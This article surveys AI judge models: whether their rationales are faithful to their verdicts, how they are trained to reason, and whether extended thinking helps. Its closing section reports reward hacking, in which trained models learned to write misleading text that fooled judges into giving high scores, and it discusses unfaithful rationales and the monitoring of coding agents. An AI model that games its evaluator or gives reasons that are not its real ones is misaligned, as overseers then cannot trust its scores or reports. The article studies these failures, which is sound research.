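# Reflection and extended thinking in AI judge models: do the stated reasons support the verdict?

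## What a judge model is and what its reasons are supposed to do

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades the output of other models, either by scoring one output or by choosing the better of two. Older tests of language models checked short answers against a key. Open requests, such as one for a travel article, have no key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model). They found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also saw two advantages over human graders. Judges can grade at a larger scale, and they give explanations with their scores, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues thought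 made the outputs interpretable. The value of this second advantage depends on how well the explanations support the scores.

Developers use judges' verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and as rewards in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to calculate rewards for medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a list of weighted criteria, and the judge rules true or false on each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, an answer that meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −2 receives (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. Training then shifts the model towards answers that receive higher rewards. Judges also check other systems, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) lists compliance monitoring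 and automated reporting among the high-stakes uses.

Comparing answers picks up small differences better than scoring them does, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring avoids this growth, but scores shift more when the judge changes. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring suits work that needs an absolute standard, such as feedback to students. The same judge can give answer A a higher score than answer B, then prefer B when comparing the two directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes this inconsistency to poor calibration of the judge's internal scale, which a direct comparison does not need.

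### Trace, verdict and rationale

The verdict is the score, preferred answer or tie that the judge gives as its final output. The rationale is the justification the judge gives with the verdict, usually a sentence or a paragraph addressed to a reader. Many current models also write a reasoning trace (or "trace") before their final output. The trace is working text, often long and often in a separate "thinking" block that the reader of the verdict never sees. Extended thinking means allowing or training a model to write a long trace before it answers. Reflection is a passage in the trace, or a further turn of the conversation, in which the model re-examines a conclusion it has reached.

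The order of these texts matters because of how language models write. They produce one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. As *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes the process, the model generates each token from the text already in its context, until it produces a stop token. Text that does not yet exist cannot enter the computation. If a judge writes its verdict first, the probability of the whole output factors as

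p(verdict | case) × p(rationale | case, verdict)

and the rationale is absent from the first factor. With the order reversed it is

p(rationale | case) × p(verdict | case, rationale)

so the whole rationale is available as input to the verdict. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) drew the practical lesson early. Prompts at the time asked for the conclusion first, and the paper replaced them with a template that puts the explanation before the score.

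A rationale written after the verdict had no influence on it, but may still be accurate. If a judge rejected an answer because of a wrong date and then gives that error as its reason, it has described its decision correctly. A trace written before the verdict can influence it, but may not, for instance if the model's internal state already favoured one answer before the trace began. The request for reasons is a separate influence, because it is in the prompt before the model writes either the reasons or the verdict. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision.

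Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote the critique first with judges that gave the verdict first. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, ruled on criteria for medical and scientific answers, and a larger model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. Critique and verdict agreed more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight settings, even though a critique written after the verdict cannot influence it. Once the verdict is written, the model only has to produce a critique that fits. However, Arunkumar V (2026) notes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that users cannot turn off GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, so it could have gone through the same points in a hidden trace before giving its verdict.

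### Support, soundness and faithfulness

In an invented example, a user asks how long light takes to reach the Earth from the Sun and from the Moon. Answer A gives the times in one line, as about eight minutes and twenty seconds from the Sun and about 1.3 seconds from the Moon. Answer B takes four paragraphs, explains the distances, and gives the correct time for the Sun but 13 seconds for the Moon. The judge, instructed to choose the more accurate answer, picks A, the shorter one, and gives the rationale "Answer A is more accurate."

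A rationale supports a verdict if, read on its own, it implies that verdict. Here it plainly does. This test can be done without knowing astronomy or seeing the two answers, which makes it easy to run but limits what it can establish. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave annotators judges' rationales without the question or the answers. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the annotators could still recover that verdict from 87 per cent of the rationales, so most mistaken verdicts came with reasons that supported them.

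Reasons are sound if they are true of the case, relevant, and sufficient for the verdict. "More accurate" is true of answer A, but it does not identify what is wrong with B. Under the strict instructions for checking rationales in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a rationale earns no credit for saying only that one answer is more accurate, or for citing conciseness. A rationale that pointed to B's figure for the Moon would pass.

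Researchers often approximate the soundness of a judge's reasons by comparing them with those of competent people, but competent people disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The examiner who gave 1.0 did so because the answer never cited the decisive section of the law, while another treated that section as implicit. A judge model, Claude 4.6 Opus, identified the same omission as the first examiner but awarded 5.5. Judges can therefore make the same correct observation about an answer and still give it very different scores.

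A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. Suppose this judge tends to prefer short answers. It might have picked A for its length and written "accuracy" because the instructions asked about accuracy. One test is to correct B's figure for the Moon and change nothing else. If the judge still picks A and still cites accuracy, the error was not needed for the verdict. The error may still have contributed, because A's length and B's error could each have been enough to produce the verdict.

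The table fixes the verdict (A wins) and the instruction (choose the more accurate answer), and varies the rest.

| Rationale | B's figure for the Moon | What produced the verdict | Support | Soundness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B gets the Moon wrong" | Wrong | The error | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "B gets the Moon wrong" | Wrong | A's brevity | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "B gets the Moon wrong" | Right | The judge's mistaken belief that it is wrong | Pass | Fail | Pass |
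| "B gets the Moon wrong" | Right | A's brevity | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "A is shorter" | Wrong | A's brevity | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An astronomer who checked the rationale in the second row would find no errors, but would not learn about the judge's preference for short answers. The rationale in the last row is useless as a justification, since brevity does not imply accuracy, but it is the only one in the table that discloses that preference. For a real judge, nobody can fill in the third column by looking, because the process behind the decision is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

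### Plausible and faithful explanations

The distinction behind the second row is older than judge models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that research on explaining language software had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example was a component trained on human-written explanations to generate a text for each of a model's decisions. This training makes the texts resemble human explanations but doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model reached its decisions.

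They used this to derive rules for testing. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model works would not need the explanation. The test also should not depend on correct answers to the task, because a faithful explanation would show the causes of a wrong decision too. They also warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, and imagined a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct outputs, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

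Any explanation shorter than the process it explains leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which might be adequate for one task or range of inputs and poor for another.

Plausibility also differs from soundness, although studies that use human ratings can blur the two. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis explained in technical language, which a layperson may find convincing but a doctor may recognise as flawed. Experts who compare a judge's reasons with their own are measuring something close to soundness, but not faithfulness.

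### Who needs which standard

Support and soundness matter first to someone appealing a verdict. A student whose essay failed can object that the stated reason is false, or that it does not justify the mark, without any theory of how the judge works. But a sound reason may not be enough to act on. Arunkumar V examines a family whose application for public housing fails under two rules: their assets exceed 100,000 dollars, and they own a suitable home. A language model cited only the assets when explaining the denial. The explanation was true and the asset rule did apply, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar V studied, at least 95 per cent of denials with two or more such reasons could not be reversed by fixing any one of them. Judge models asked whether the stated reasons were correct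 passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge asked whether acting on the explanation would work detected the failures. An appellant therefore needs to know every reason for the denial, which demands more of an explanation than soundness.

An auditor who wants to predict what a judge will do in unexamined cases needs its stated reasons to be faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test for this on the basis that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related cases. They tested 18 models on two-way decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, using other language models as the observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, although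 an auditor relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would not swerve.

Such failures were a minority. Explanations reduced the observers' prediction errors by 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, while 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to report by introspection on the process that generates its outputs, because it has no access to that process. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the model having no access at all, though the advantage is small and part of it may come from the model having seen its own trace.

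Someone training a model on a judge's verdicts needs more from the judge, because training amplifies whatever actually raises the score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, as judges. A user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each within 100 characters. Both judges preferred the same set of advertisements as the human expert. The expert had noted four points, including that the losing set omitted the product's name and broke the limit. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four. Those from o3-mini matched none. It praised the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and its reasons included no check of the length. For this pair, the two verdicts are equally good training data. But if o3-mini's stated reasons are the ones that determine its verdicts, a model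 trained on thousands of those verdicts would learn to announce that it had kept to the limit. Comparing the stated reasons with the expert's list cannot show whether they determine the verdicts, which is a question of faithfulness.

The requirement is looser when a developer uses the judge's comments to revise an answer and ignores the verdict. The comments have to be sound, but they need not have played any part in producing the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had judges write feedback on a model's answers and let the model revise each answer once, which raised the average grade in all eight settings they tried.

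## How judges are prompted and trained to reason before ruling

The first judge models were general-purpose language models, and developers relied on prompts to make them reason. A developer might tell the judge to think step by step before ruling, give it criteria such as relevance and clarity, describe what each mark on the scale meant, or ask it to reflect on its draft verdict. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that such instructions transfer badly between tasks. Judging an essay requires several partly subjective criteria, while judging a mathematical solution requires a line-by-line check, so developers have to rewrite the prompt for each domain.

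Asking a judge model to reason before ruling does not always improve its verdicts. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's stayed at about 77 per cent.

Preference datasets record which answer people chose but rarely how they chose it, so there are few good reasoning traces for a judge to imitate. Developers therefore had models write the traces and used the verdicts to sort them. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *J1* how these methods developed. Some developers trained each judge on those of its own traces that ended in a correct verdict. Others used pairs of traces, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning, in which the model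 receives a reward for each judgment it produces, came later.

### EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues built at Meta, divides the trace into a plan and its execution. The plan sets out how to evaluate answers to this particular instruction. The execution applies the plan to the two answers and leads to the verdict. If the case consists of the instruction and both answers, the probability of a verdict is

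p(verdict | case) = Σ p(plan | instruction) × p(execution | plan, case) × p(verdict | plan, execution, case)

where the sum runs over all possible plans and executions. The plan depends only on the instruction, so in principle it cannot favour either answer. Saha and colleagues kept to this when they made the first training data, by hiding the answers from the model that wrote the plans. The finished judge, however, receives the instruction and both answers together before it writes anything. Its plan could therefore already lean towards one of them.

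Training required answer pairs with a known winner. For everyday requests, the worse answer came from a model that altered the instruction and answered the altered version. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong final result. The model then wrote five plans for each instruction and executed each plan eight times, four for each order of the answers, for a total of 40 traces per instruction. A trace counted as correct if its verdict was correct.

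Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on correct traces. They then ran two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred output more probable relative to a rejected output for the same input. The second round used new traces from the improved model. The resulting judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench, then the best reported result for a judge that generates text.

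Under this sorting rule, one of its printed traces would count as correct in full, even though it includes a doubtful criticism. A user supplied a description of "a French pub called The Phoenix" and asked for only the name and the type of establishment. Answer A gave both but added the location and price range, while answer B gave just the two items. The judge criticised both answers for writing "pub" instead of "French pub", then chose B because A had included information nobody requested. The objection to the extra information is sound and enough to decide the case, but the criticism of "pub" is doubtful, since "French" probably describes the food.

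### J1 and the group-relative advantage

J1, also from Meta, uses the same kind of artificial pairs, about 22,000 in all. Many of the requests have no single right answer, but the question of which answer is better now has one, because the developers made one of the answers worse on purpose. A program can therefore check the verdict and calculate the reward:

r = 1 if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

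Judges that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers swap places. J1's developers tried a stricter reward to discourage this. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and

r = 1 if the verdict is correct in both orders, and 0 otherwise

A judge that always chose the first answer would earn half the available reward under a rule that rewards each correct verdict, and nothing under a stricter rule that requires it to be correct in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the two rules on pairs with objectively checkable answers, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Before training, 44.1 per cent of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8 per cent with the first rule and 28.7 per cent with the stricter one. They also trained a judge that scored each answer separately, so that order could not matter, and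 rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score. This judge identified the better answer in 53.8 per cent of pairs, though it gave tied scores in 9.4 per cent. The pairwise judge trained with the stricter rule was right in both orders for 43.9 per cent of pairs.

A reward of 1 means little on an easy case that the judge nearly always gets right. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind J1, therefore samples several judgments of the same case and compares their rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage of judgment i:

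Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the judgment more probable, and a negative one less. Every token in the output receives the same advantage, from the first word of the trace to the verdict. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose a judge samples four judgments comparing two answers to the earlier question about how long light takes to reach Earth from the Sun and the Moon. Answer A is short and correct, while Answer B is longer and wrong about the Moon.

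| Judgment | Trace, in brief | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B says 13 seconds for the Moon, and the right figure is about 1.3 | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | A is shorter | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | B gets the Sun wrong (it does not) | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | B gets the Moon wrong but explains the distances well | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first three judgments therefore have an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, or about 0.58, and the fourth has −0.75 / 0.43, or about −1.73. Training reinforces the sound, irrelevant and false reasons equally. It discourages the whole fourth trace, including its correct observation about the Moon. The stricter reward would not distinguish between the first two judgments, because A is shorter than B in either order.

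If all four judgments had been A, each reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. The group would then have provided no training signal, even if the reasoning traces differed greatly in quality.

### What an outcome reward leaves open

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the point in general form. An outcome reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. Averaged over all the traces a judge might write for a case, it comes to

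Σ p(trace | case) × p(correct verdict | case, trace) = p(correct verdict | case)

Two judges that are equally likely to reach the correct verdict earn the same average reward, even if one always gives sound reasons in its trace and the other never does.

Outcome rewards can still change the traces, because the trace comes before the verdict and training favours traces that tend to lead to correct verdicts. If shorter answers in the training data are often wrong, a judge that prefers short answers will earn less reward than one that checks facts. Where a shortcut predicts the correct verdict as well as a proper check does, the reward no longer favours checking. Whether the reasons get better or worse therefore depends on the model and the data, and has to be measured.

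Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained two judges based on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, rewarding them only for correct verdicts. They used an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO. They then counted how many correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive points in a reference explanation. On a test set with human preferences and comments, the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of its correct verdicts with reasons that missed those points also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. That share rose by nearly nine points on each of two other test sets.

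The 8-billion-parameter judge did not show the same decline. Its share of misaligned reasons fell slightly on the first test set, from 45.8 to 44.6 per cent, and rose by about one and two points on the others. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference explanations or compiled them from human comments, and then graded the judges against them, so a valid reason that the reference left out could count as misaligned. That makes the absolute percentages hard to interpret, but it does not easily explain the larger judge's decline, since the references and the grader were the same before and after training. Outcome training can therefore raise accuracy while the reasons get worse, though it doesn't always do so.

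One response is to reward the reasons as well. Lai and colleagues reward the judge only if its verdict is correct and its reasons match the reference, and Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons. Adding the two rewards can hide which one the judge earned. If a correct verdict and good reasons each earn one point, a correct verdict with bad reasons gets the same total as a wrong verdict with good reasons. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes a method that normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that less of this information is lost.

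Sun and colleagues instead compare different reasons for the same correct verdict, without a reference explanation. They sample eight judgments of each case. Other language models help score each rationale on whether its claims are valid, whether it covers the important issues, and whether it supports the verdict. Judgments with correct verdicts always rank above those with incorrect ones. If all eight verdicts are correct, the judgments with the best and worst rationales become the preferred and rejected examples, provided the gap between their scores is large enough. GRPO with an outcome reward provides no training signal in these cases.

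About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from such cases. Adding them to outcome-only training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent on JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions, and from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent on another benchmark. Judges trained without regard to the quality of their reasons were therefore somewhat less accurate too. Sun and colleagues caution that their tests do not establish that the improved rationales reflect how the judge decides.

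### Reward Reasoning Models and Think-J

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses an outcome reward to train smaller relatives of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which already write long traces. Training used about 420,000 answer pairs and no example traces of judging. The judge receives +1 for choosing the better answer and −1 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so these rewards are equivalent to J1's 1 and 0. In the example of four judgments, the advantages would again be +0.58 and −1.73.

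The judge compares exactly two answers and is not allowed to declare a tie. Its developers use a knockout tournament to choose among larger sets, which takes 31 comparisons for 32 answers, instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair. A version trained on the same pairs to give its verdict without a reasoning trace did worse on RewardBench's reasoning questions but better on its difficult chat questions.

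Training also made reflection, or at least its vocabulary, more common. The developers searched the traces for words such as "wait" and sorted them by the kind of reasoning they signal. Signs of reflection appeared in 63.28 per cent of the trained judge's outputs, compared with 52.75 per cent for the model it started from, although the reward did not require it. J1 similarly learned to draw up criteria, produce reference answers and re-evaluate the responses in its traces. The conference version of *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes repeated self-correction of first assessments.

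A count of such words cannot show whether reflection improved the verdict. In one trace from the Reward Reasoning Model, "Wait" introduces only a reminder that the judge may not call both answers good or both bad. The extra reflection also did not guarantee sound reasons. Lai and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained as a judge. On the test set with human comments, the Reward Reasoning Model was 74.7 per cent accurate and Qwen3-14B 74.1 per cent, but 59.0 per cent of the Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts had misaligned reasons, compared with 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The models differ in origin and size, so the gap cannot be attributed to reward training alone.

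Think-J, by contrast, starts with example traces. Huang and colleagues narrowed 10,000 answer pairs to 707 that were accurate, varied and difficult. They counted a pair as difficult if a judge model got it wrong at least once in three attempts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for these pairs. Fine-tuning on this set raised Llama-3-8B's RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5.

Huang and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the judge. The online method was GRPO, with 1 point for a correct verdict, a half-point penalty for badly formatted output, and a further term for how strongly the judge preferred its choice. Without the penalty, the 32-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 90.5 to 79.4. J1 had found no benefit from rewarding the format, so such details do not transfer reliably between training methods.

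The offline method gave a second model, the critic, a case and a verdict, and had it write a trace leading to that verdict. When the judge had ruled correctly, the critic argued for the wrong answer, and its trace became the rejected example. When the judge had ruled wrongly, the critic argued for the right answer, and its trace became the preferred example. The critic's traces were rationalisations, since the verdict was fixed before the reasoning began, but they still made good training material. Llama-3-8B scored 83.2 on RewardBench with this method and 84.1 with the online one, in which the judge had to reach the verdict through its own reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.3 and 85.3.

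### Traces fitted to a known verdict

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct the reasoning behind human grades. Their data contained people's grades for stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers, but no record of how the graders had decided. They used rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates and keeping only those that pass a test. A reasoning model graded each item sixteen times and wrote a trace of its reasoning each time. The researchers kept the first trace whose grade matched the human one.

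Such a match is weak evidence that the trace resembles the person's reasoning. On a five-point scale, a judge that chose marks at random would match the human mark at least once in sixteen attempts about 97 per cent of the time. Reasoning models do not grade at random, but the calculation shows that the filter is easy to pass. Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider a matching trace more likely, though not guaranteed, to approximate the person's thinking, and they do not study whether the traces are valid.

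Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter judge on the reconstructed traces raised its average agreement with human grades over eight grading tasks from 0.197 to 0.281, measured by Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 when two sets of grades put the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Training on the human grades alone gave 0.191, slightly worse than no training. On one task, grading how engaging a short story was, agreement fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

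The comparison with the judge trained on marks alone does not isolate the value of the traces' content. That judge started from a model built to write a reasoning trace but learned to answer without one, so some of the gap may come from not reasoning at all. Training another judge on traces that reached the right mark for poor reasons would have separated the two effects.

The traces also helped models that only their developers can retrain. Zhang, Gao and colleagues had a language model summarise them into clearer grading instructions, which they gave to four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. Human graders gave one story 2 out of 5 for complexity. Under the original instructions, Claude gave it 1, citing its lack of structure, and DeepSeek gave it 3, counting its surreal and disjointed passages as complexity. The revised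 instructions were to identify elements such as characters and setting first, and then assess how well the story developed and connected them. Both models then gave it 2. This method is a return to prompting, but the detailed instructions come from sampled traces and human marks instead of a developer's own account of the task.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues also replaced the reconstructed traces with explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human mark. To test whether each explanation supported its mark, they removed the mark and had another model check that the remaining text still led to it. They then used the explanations to write new grading instructions for three tasks. For chatbot answers, agreement with people rose from 0.354 to 0.376, slightly above the 0.370 for the original traces, although the average size of the errors increased. For story engagement, agreement rose from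 0.303 to 0.330, compared with 0.380 for the traces, and for news summaries it rose from 0.166 to 0.172, compared with 0.188. Agreement rose on all three tasks even though the explanations were written to fit a known mark, so better agreement after training on traces is not evidence that the traces record how a person or model reached the original verdict.

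## Comparisons of verdicts given with and without extended reasoning

The most direct way to measure what a reasoning trace contributes to a verdict is to have one judge model rule on the same cases with and without extended thinking. Many current models have a setting that turns extended thinking on or off, so researchers can keep the model, the prompt and the cases the same.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares verdicts given with and without thinking by three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, thinking raised the largest judge's accuracy from 79.1 to 89.7 per cent and used 1.82 times as much computation. With thinking off, putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy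 by only 4.5 points and used 8.16 times as much computation. The researchers also gave the judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for, with thinking off. The table shows the largest judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
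| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

The rubric helped more than thinking did on safety questions. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the need to apply a policy when judging safety. The rubric stated the policy, including when a refusal is a mistake, while a judge reasoning without it had to supply its own. Even with thinking, the smallest judge stayed below 50 per cent, the score for guessing, on the hard chat and safety questions.

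Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made the judge worse. In individual cases, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps and hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant points. The researchers then trained a small network to decide for each case whether to turn reasoning on. On new cases similar to its training data, this matched and often beat a judge that always reasoned, with about half the computation. Where it did better, reasoning must have turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

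On hard questions, judge models seem to use the trace partly to work out the right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter judge that used extended thinking with Kev-4B, a model of the same size that gives its verdict without writing a trace. The thinking judge was 15.7 points more accurate on JudgeBench than Kev-4B working from a checklist. When Kev-4B had a reference answer to compare against, it scored 4.0 points higher than the thinking judge, but the difference was not statistically significant. The thinking judge took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, and Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

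This may explain why Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found no benefit from more reasoning. They gave ten current reasoning models a very difficult question, another model's answer and the verified correct answer, and asked whether the other model's answer was right. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. But the test was unlikely to reveal a large effect, because the researchers took the judges' own consensus as the correct verdict on 553 of the 600 items and decided only the other 47 themselves. On those 47, changing the effort altered 13.5 per cent of the verdicts but shifted accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the changes were about as likely to make a verdict wrong as right. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

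### Stronger judges and required rationales

Most of these gains come from small models, but Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) included much stronger ones. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into records of real AI coding sessions. Sixteen judges scored 2,904 of these records for severity from 1 to 10, once with thinking off and once with it set to high. Apollo compared their scores with reference scores from a more elaborate process, in which several models were told what the inserted failure was. It measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, compares the order of two sets of scores.

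Extended thinking raised the small judges' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, reached only 0.69 without it. The strongest judges' correlations barely changed. Claude Sonnet 5 already scored 0.89 without thinking, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.012 with it.

Apollo suggests that its output format may explain this. Every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale and typically gave its score 60 to 80 per cent of the way through its output, so even with thinking off, a judge wrote most of its rationale before the score. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because the small judges also had to write a rationale and thinking still helped them. The reference scores may also have left the strongest judges little room to improve. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 correlated with each other at 0.93, which was higher than any judge's correlation with the reference.

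*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared how consistent judges were with and without a written rationale. Thirteen judges first compared answers to 650 questions, giving a rationale before each verdict. The researchers then told judges to give only the verdict. The measures of consistency included how often a judge changed its preference when the answers swapped places. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, removing the rationale made almost all judges less consistent. When all six answers came from one capable model, and so were harder to tell apart, the results were mixed. Qwen3-30B became 52 per cent less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. *PRIMEAPE* also found that requesting rationales had mixed effects.

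Among the thirteen judges, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. The same researchers found that raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high made it only slightly more consistent. Having a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers reduced changes of preference by 16.1 per cent. Without the fixed rubric, judges seem to have used different criteria for different pairs, so a rationale that correctly states the criteria for one verdict may be little help in predicting the next.

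### Judges used to train other models

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly as a source of training rewards, because the model being trained keeps producing new answers and learns which ones score highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of these rewards.

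The researchers made gpt-oss-120b the gold-standard judge, meaning that its scores counted as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from the results. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's traces as well as its scores, a method called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, with the reward

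r = 1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

for a valid score. A judge that was three points off would receive 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce properly formatted output.

Before training, the Qwen3 models generally agreed more closely with the gold standard when they reasoned. Training raised agreement for both reasoning and non-reasoning judges and made the gap between them much smaller. On this evidence alone, a developer might have chosen a non-reasoning judge to save money.

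Liu and colleagues then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three other models, and had the gold-standard judge score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their gold-standard scores fell. They had learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

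With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores also rose, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when the researchers read about a hundred outputs from one of the models trained with these judges, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to consistently write text that misled the judge into giving high scores. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to guard against this did not work. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, where the model won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

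The table compares the judges that Liu and colleagues tried. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Models trained with it, as scored by the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | Scores fell |
| The same, with gold-standard rubrics | 0.897 | Scores fell |
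| 8 billion, reasoning, trained by rewards alone | 0.860 | Scores fell |
| 8 billion, imitating short traces (about 43 tokens) | 0.799 | More severe reward hacking than with medium traces |
| 8 billion, imitating medium traces (about 200 tokens) | 0.860 | Better, but below the long-trace judge |
| 8 billion, imitating long traces (about 980 tokens) | 0.893 | High scores, from misleading outputs |

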